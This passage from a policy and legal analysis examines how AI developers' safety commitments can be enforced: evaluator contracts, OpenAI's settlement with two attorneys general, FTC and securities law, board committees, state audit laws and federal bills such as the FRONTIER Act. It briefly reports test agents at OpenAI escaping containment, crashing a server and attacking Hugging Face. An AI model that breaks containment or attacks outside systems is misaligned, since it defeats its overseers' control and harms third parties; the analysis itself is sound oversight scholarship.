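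*SIGA v. PharmAthene*, decided by Delaware's Supreme Court in 2013, is closer to the situation of an AI evaluator. SIGA owned a promising smallpox drug but was short of money in 2006. It drew up a term sheet with PharmAthene, marked "Non Binding Terms", for a licence to the drug. The companies then signed a loan contract and a merger agreement. In both, they promised to negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with the term sheet if the merger failed. The merger failed. By then the drug looked much more valuable, and SIGA demanded $100 million upfront instead of $6 million.

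The court held that the promise to negotiate was enforceable and that SIGA had broken it in bad faith. Because the two companies would otherwise have reached an agreement, PharmAthene could claim its lost profit. The eventual judgment was about $195 million, and SIGA went into bankruptcy protection.

Like SIGA's term sheet, Amodei's September essay is fairly detailed but not binding by itself. Suppose Anthropic had signed a two-page agreement with METR that month to negotiate in good faith in accordance with the essay. If Anthropic had later demanded a veto over publication, that demand would have contradicted the essay's words "without editorial control", and METR would have had a reasonable legal claim.

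Without such a document, a court would probably find no contract. Altman addressed his post to the public, nobody gave him anything in return, and he left nearly every term open. The White House Accord is signed, but it also leaves most terms open, and evaluators are not parties to it. An evaluator that hired staff because of Altman's post might claim *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine that compensates people for relying on a promise. But courts require a clear promise, and "we will do the same" is not very clear.

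The distinction may soon matter at OpenAI, where METR's second assessment is "pending mutual agreement" on scope. A court would probably treat those words alone as an agreement to agree, which isn't binding. But if the signed contract adds a duty to negotiate the scope in good faith, OpenAI can't refuse to discuss it.

Even an evaluator with a strong case may never sue, because it would be suing the company whose models it needs to study, and other developers would notice. PharmAthene went to court in 2006 and received its last payment in 2016. An AI model would be obsolete long before a dispute that slow ended. The damages could also be tiny. METR charges nothing for its assessments, so it has no lost profit to claim. When a party breaks a promise to negotiate, California courts, unlike Delaware's, have limited damages to what the other side spent in reliance on the promise. An evaluator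 might recover the cost of tools it had built for one developer, but the public would still not get the report.

The evaluator also has to find out about the breach. If a developer withholds records that the contract covers, an employee may be the only person who can report it, and October's dismissals at OpenAI gave employees a reason to keep quiet. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers fired, said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). Korbak said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

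Careful drafting can make up for some of these weaknesses:

- The contract can fix a sum that the developer owes if it ends access early. American courts refuse to enforce a sum meant as a punishment, so it has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, such as the evaluator's staff costs for the rest of the term.
- It can name someone else who may enforce it, such as a foundation that funds evaluators but needs no access itself.
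- It can send disputes to an arbitrator who must decide within weeks.
- It can let the evaluator publish its draft and the reason for the breakdown if the developer ends access early.

The right to publish is probably the most useful of these, because the evaluator can use it without going to court, and the developer would have to sue to stop it. An evaluator that has lost access would have to go to court to get it back.

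### OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general

A public authority doesn't depend on a developer for access, and it can bargain with something the developer needs. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this leverage to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, ran his own investigation.

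In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". But its alternative to an agreement with the two attorneys general was poor. Restructuring over their objections would have invited litigation, and delay was expensive. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, the $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a more ordinary company.

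It kept the nonprofit in control of a new *public benefit corporation*, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main safety terms in the memorandum are these:

- On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of its shareholders.
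- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. A separate contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information.
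- The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

None of these terms mentions outside evaluators, but the memorandum protects the committee that will receive Transluce's findings. It is also harder for OpenAI to leave than any of its other safety commitments. OpenAI can terminate it only with California's written consent, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes. California kept its right to sue OpenAI over anything else, although settlements often require the authority to give up its claims.

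The memorandum's provisions on changes are weaker. OpenAI can't cancel the agreement alone, but its nonprofit can materially reduce the committee's authority after giving the attorney general "advance notice", and the memorandum doesn't specify how much. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in who controls the company. Notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but not a veto. The committee may also halt a release but is never required to, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

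### What is known of OpenAI's compliance

The most detailed review comes from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates, examined 20 OpenAI commitments in September. Nathan Calvin, who later criticised Anthropic, co-wrote the review. The coalition rated five commitments as met and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more. It called three "potentially noncompliant" and one partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. It found no clear breach.

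The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can see. For example, nobody has published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so the reviewers could only assume that it is in force. The attorneys general may know more because they can ask at their regular meetings, but what happens there is not public either.

The most important of the three doubtful ratings is on the duty to consider only the mission. According to the review, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. These decisions were poor in hindsight, but they don't prove a breach, because the duty applies to directors and employees seem to have made the decisions. A court would need to know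 whether directors were involved and whether they were thinking about money, and they are unlikely to have written down that they were.

OpenAI kept a more precise commitment on time. It had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and in September it chose Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The appointment was exactly what OpenAI had promised, but the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, dismisses it as the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

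It is harder to tell whether the first annual report is overdue. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote its review, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. But the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it may finish the year and then take some months to write the report. A fixed date would have made clear whether the report was late.

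Opinions of the deal as a whole differ less than the critics' tone suggests. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though it said the outcome still went against the charitable mission.

Other developers may never face a similar review. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. An authority can still gain leverage by suing, as the California Attorney General's Office did on 16 November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company. The claims are brought under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum.

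### Deception law

California's suit against OpenAI treats public statements about safety as grounds for punishing a company. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

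The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

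Statements about the present are the easiest to test. If a developer advertises that independent evaluators have employee-level access to its systems, and they don't, the claim is false. Promises about the future are harder to test, because a company can make one sincerely and later change its mind. If OpenAI dropped its November assessments but kept citing them as support for its commitments under the accord, a regulator could argue that this was deceptive. The regulator would have little basis for that argument if OpenAI announced that the assessments had ended.

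Materiality could also be a problem. Many people use ChatGPT without knowing who evaluates it. A bank or hospital that chose a supplier because of the supplier's outside evaluations would make a better witness.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it can rarely obtain money for a first offence. Its usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation. States have similar laws, and the Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI and Altman under one, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

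The size of a state penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 reported incidents counted once against the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

OpenAI earns that amount in about four minutes, based on the annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion that the Associated Press reported for September. But courts can instead base penalties on the number of misleading messages. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, after a judge had counted the individual communications. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than either sum.

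### Outside assessments under FTC orders

FTC orders sometimes require outside assessments, so there is a record of how such checks have worked. After accusing Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the agency obtained a 20-year order in 2012 that required an independent professional to assess every two years whether Facebook's privacy programme was effective. Facebook paid the assessor and chose it, subject to the FTC's approval. It chose the accounting firm PwC.

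PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. Yet during that period Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from its users without their permission. The data was later found to cover as many as 87 million people. A 2018 study by the lawyer Megan Gray found that assessments under the FTC's privacy orders often relied on what management told the assessor and were much less demanding than the word "audit" suggests.

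The FTC learned from its weak first order against Facebook. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, under which the assessor must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The order also bars Facebook from misrepresenting facts to the assessor and requires an independent privacy committee on its board. The FTC could punish Facebook and demand better terms, but an evaluator that signs a weak contract with a developer has no such power.

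AI developers could one day face orders like these. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Such demands can uncover a breach that no evaluator was allowed to see, but they don't show that the FTC will bring a case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump, who appoints the commissioners, wants AI firms to police themselves.

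### Statements in a share prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, that contains the prospectus for buyers. Anthropic's registration statement became public in November, as thezvi noted.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care, so several groups of lawyers have a reason to check each safety claim before the sale.

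The sums can be very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1.5 trillion sells 4% of its shares, for $60 billion. Its prospectus states that outside evaluators can publish without its approval, but an undisclosed clause gives it a veto. If the share price falls by 5% when the veto becomes public, and the company can't show that something else caused the fall, buyers who still hold all those shares could claim about $3 billion.

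Vague statements carry much less risk because courts usually dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as too general for an investor to rely on. A company is liable for an opinion only if it did not hold that opinion or left out facts needed to keep it from being misleading. Warnings also help, because a company that describes the evaluators' access in its prospectus and adds that it may reduce that access at any time has told buyers the truth.

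Section 11 also tests whether the registration statement was accurate when the sale went ahead. If Anthropic described METR's access correctly and ended that access six months later, the prospectus would not become false. Later statements to investors fall under a different rule, which requires proof of intent or recklessness.

Securities law is good at deterring false claims about outside evaluation, but it protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Investors who expect faster releases might welcome the end of an evaluation, and if the share price rises, they have no loss to recover. So the law gives a company little reason to continue an evaluation.

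OpenAI may be the next to face this test. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its pilots with Apollo and Transluce may have ended by the time it publishes a full prospectus, and its lawyers will have to decide how to describe the pilots.

### What a board committee can compel

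The kind of board committee the accord calls for can act much faster than a court. If the board has delegated enough authority to it, the committee can order managers to delay a release, pay for a re-test or give evaluators the records they asked for.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used such power. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He recalled no pushback. His testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain, is fairly good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but it doesn't show how long the delays were or what the committee was worried about.

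The attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of test because it happened before any decision to release a model. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI also hasn't explained which actions count as "safety and security" and so need the committee's approval. If internal tests don't count, the committee may learn of a dangerous one only afterwards.

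It may also lack the staff to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, a default that favours the overseer when talks fail. But most of the directors who would have to invoke it also sit on the company's board.

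Committees at other companies are less secure. Under Delaware law, a board can normally change a committee's powers or replace its members. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board, so a committee there could probably overrule a product manager but would struggle to overrule Zuckerberg for long.

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignore warnings. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors breach their duty if they make no real effort to monitor a central risk or consciously disregard red flags. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, shareholders brought such a claim against Boeing's directors, who settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, paid by insurers. An evaluator's report that a monitoring system doesn't work would be a clear red flag, so sending it to a committee makes it legally riskier for directors to ignore.

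But these claims are hard to win, and the successful ones have mostly involved risks that the law already regulated, such as aircraft and food safety. A committee that ignored advice given under a voluntary accord would have a stronger defense than Boeing's directors had.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders who together own $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. A few wealthy supporters of outside evaluation could meet that threshold, but they would probably lose, because the law protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

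### Why legal exposure can make firms promise less

Deception and securities law apply to what a company chooses to claim, so a developer worried about liability can either keep its promises or promise less. The wording of OpenAI's two frameworks is consistent with promising less, and so is Amodei's defence of Anthropic's looser compliance document.

Openness about failures carries a similar risk. OpenAI itself had reported the 80 incidents that Bonta cites against it, according to IBTimes UK, and the state also relies on a research report that OpenAI published on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Developers that see candid disclosures become evidence in a lawsuit may write down less, or give evaluators a narrower scope so that fewer reports exist for a court to demand.

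This doesn't justify giving companies immunity, because OpenAI would also be in trouble if it had hidden the incidents and an employee had revealed them. But a regulator could impose smaller penalties on companies that disclose incidents promptly and reserve the largest for those that conceal them.

A developer can't stay vague when it needs something from the other side. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, and they would not have agreed if it had said nothing about safety. If it now wants to settle California's lawsuit, the state could ask for outside evaluators with defined access and a right to publish, and for a court to hear disputes. OpenAI could refuse and go to trial, but if it accepted the terms, it could not end them later without the court or the state finding out.

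## Audit duties in law, and what developers ask in return

OpenAI accepted terms from two attorneys general because it wanted something from them, but a legislature can impose terms without waiting for a company to want something. A statute applies to every company that fits its definition, including those that never made a pledge. A company that dislikes the statute has to persuade the legislature to change it.

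### The parts of an audit duty

An audit law has to define who is covered, what standard their conduct is judged by, and who is qualified to audit them. It also has to require a report to someone who can act on it and include a penalty. The White House Accord has no penalty and leaves most of the other points to the companies that signed it.

The table compares two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

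| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Covered party | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Providers of models posing systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Standard | The developer's own published safety framework | The developer's own published safety framework | Duties in the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, with details in the code |
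| Qualified auditor | None required | None required | Qualified outside evaluators, for signatories of the code, with exceptions |
| Report | Public reports on models; incidents to the state within 15 days | Public reports on models; incidents to the state within 72 hours | Reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

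Neither state law requires an audit. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could probably comply by disclosing that no outsiders were involved.

The penalties also differ. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion.

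Europe's requirement for outside evaluation is in the code, which companies sign voluntarily. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must find another way to show the European Commission that it meets the Act. Signatories may skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are so scarce. METR, one of the evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

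Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but it also gives Congress more than a year to override the requirement before the first audit.

California then passed two laws about auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), outside evaluators that a government has approved to test whether developers meet safety criteria. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry lets the public see who is auditing and lets the state remove auditors from the list, but it has little effect on a developer that no law requires to hire an auditor.

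*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The audit clauses fit this pattern.

### What drafting removed

In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 after an expert report commissioned by Newsom recommended outside assessment. The expanded bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The audit clause was gone by September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later.

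In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei doesn't specify whether the stronger SB 53 that Anthropic wanted included audits. New York's bill had also required an annual outside audit, but its sponsors dropped that requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul later obtained changes that cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

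Technology trade groups opposed both bills, but it is hard to assign responsibility for the deletions because amended texts don't record who asked for them. California's clause left more than four years to train auditors, so the reasonable argument that few organisations could have done these audits in 2025 was a weak reason to delete it.

In March 2025, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained that the third draft of the code still included burdensome external risk assessments. The final code still asks for outside evaluations of models, but these are narrower than risk assessments, which also cover how a company uses and protects a model. CCIA's complaint may not have been the reason for the change.

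### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than these laws contained. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company wanted only transparency rules in 2025 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed the real ones. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models had removed that uncertainty. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

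Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets". He also wanted protections against political favouritism.

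President Trump's executive order of that month relied on voluntary testing, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted it to go further. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic published a detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework, which adds public investment in defences against biological and other threats.

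Anthropic attached a condition about *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the company's position that Congress should not block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. The framework, in a passage quoted by thezvi, defined such a law as a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Critics soon used this precise standard against the company.

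### The FRONTIER Act and the leaked draft

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to submit to assessment by licensed IVOs. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a large developer is one that in the past 36 months earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

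In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the two bills with the principles that Amodei published at the end of November.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's second essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a federal licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
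| Stopping a model | The commerce secretary orders it, and the developer can contest the order | The Commerce Department must ask a federal court | Government may block training or use |
| Later rules | Broad powers for the agency | Almost none | Left open |
| State law | No new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Similar, with limits on state orders to suspend a model | States may go further in most areas |

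Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out bonuses for favourable reports but leave evaluators hoping to be hired again, the incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, predicting that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing helps because auditors then risk losing their licence as well as their clients.

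The bills differ most on what happens to a model while its danger is in dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make a detailed case to a federal judge, who would give no special weight to its view or the evaluator's. The developer could keep using the model until the judge ruled.

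Once an order is issued under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can seek a fast hearing at which the secretary must justify it. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Anthropic's threshold for intervention is also high. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. That list omits automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's June essay, though Hashim says the draft handles it in other ways.

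Calvin pointed out that the judge must weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but has no instruction to weigh the harm of refusing the order. Adding one sentence would fix this.

Anthropic had reason to distrust orders that take effect without a court. US export controls had forced it to suspend two models on 12 June, and it could not restore access until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. thezvi draws the opposite lesson from the June episode, arguing that Washington can already improvise ways to stop a model, so a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge would be an improvement.

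An emergency order that lapses after two weeks unless a court confirms it would meet both concerns. It would stop a dangerous model at once, and an official acting on a grudge would soon have to give the court evidence for the order.

Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Bullock notes that it would keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information. But he thinks the access clause has problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches that the government compels. If an evaluator enters a company's offices under a federal law, a court could treat the evaluator as acting for the government. This problem doesn't arise when a company invites evaluators in by contract, so a statutory right of access needs more careful drafting than a contractual one.

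### How Anthropic answered its critics

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction put Anthropic "on the defensive". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not displace any of those laws.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the ideas from June into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. thezvi prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the language on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators, and said the company was working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator.

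On the power to block models, Cimino compared the draft to workplace safety law, where officials also go to court in an emergency. thezvi answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, which makes waiting for a judge much more dangerous.

thezvi also complained that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the draft's thresholds, so nobody would have had to report it. Cimino's account suggests otherwise, because the draft has a separate duty to report when a model breaks containment and enters outside systems. It would also let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, which thezvi calls a big improvement. But an attack like that one would probably not have met the threshold for halting a model.

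Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation:

- Developers must assess risks before training models or using them internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models.
- Evaluators must work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- Developers must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
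- Capabilities may not pass certain thresholds until safeguards catch up.

Licensing was absent from the October draft but returned in this list, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported. On state law, Amodei now wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also rejected another concession that developers sometimes seek, immunity from lawsuits in return for passing an audit, writing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have offered similar protection by giving certified developers a defence against some claims.

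thezvi agrees with him on both points but asks who would judge the risk assessments, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. The principles will not answer that until they become a bill. Anthropic's own pilot of the waiting period also lasts only 14 days, well below the period Amodei suggests for the law.

### An audit duty in exchange for state law

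The US constitution lets Congress override, or preempt, state law. Many developers and Republicans want it to do so for AI, and Democrats who want federal audits have needed Republican votes. Cimino told critics that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't constrain regulation. An audit duty was one thing supporters of preemption could offer in return.

Obernolte and Trahan proposed such an exchange in June in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its audit duties and its freeze on the broadest state powers would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

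Others publicly opposed the draft. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements against the draft in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

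The sponsors made concessions in stages. In July, the FRONTIER Act limited preemption to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, credited the change to "substantial engagement and feedback". On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a further rewrite with *floor preemption*, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the change.

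### The case for one national standard

Developers train a model once and release it everywhere. If ten states each required their own audit of the same model, evaluators would repeat much of the work, and there are too few of them for that. A federal agency can also draw on classified intelligence about weapons and protect people in states that pass no law. Cimino cites nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal law already displaces some state rules.

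CCIA estimates that preempting differing state AI rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the bills had nothing to do with frontier safety. An audit duty that reaches a handful of very large developers would hardly slow a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI, so the estimate has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act.

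The argument about duplicated audits is much better, but it doesn't require Congress to abolish state powers. States could agree to accept one audit report and ask only for whatever it leaves out. SB 53 already does something similar for incidents by letting California's emergency services office accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

### The case that preemption removes stronger rules

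State laws are the only American statutes in force on frontier AI safety, and a federal ceiling on state regulation would stop the states from improving them. The California Attorney General's office (2025) made this case in a letter to congressional leaders, noting that California regulates technology heavily and is still home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies.

Illinois would lose the most under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which reserves outside auditing and two other subjects for the federal government. That version bars "new substantive obligations", and a court might read "new" as sparing laws already passed, but Hashim reads it as displacing Illinois's SB 315 along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

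There could also be a gap between the end of a state duty and the start of the federal one. Suppose Congress passed a bill in spring 2027 that displaced state audit laws at once, the Commerce Department then took 18 months to write licensing rules, and developers had another year to complete their first audit. The first federal report would arrive in autumn 2029, more than a year and a half after Illinois' audits were due to begin. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is in operation.

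Anthropic's October draft would also have limited the courts. Hashim reports that it was meant to stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. By October, eight states were asking a court to bar OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Such a clause could have blocked the order the states sought.

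The Trump administration has also tried to hold back state AI laws without a federal statute. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia, and the bill died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator. A federal floor could protect states from some lawsuits, but it would not protect them from this kind of political pressure.

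With a floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires a yearly audit by an auditor the developer has never paid, while federal law requires continuous access for an evaluator the developer pays. The state rule is stronger on independence and the federal rule on access. The simplest solution is to compare the laws clause by clause and apply the stricter clause, though industry could fairly object that this brings back much of the patchwork of state rules it wanted to end.

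### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The state laws are secure for now, because no federal bill has passed. House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. In August one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September *markup*, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. At the end of November Trahan had not yet released the full text of her rewrite. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

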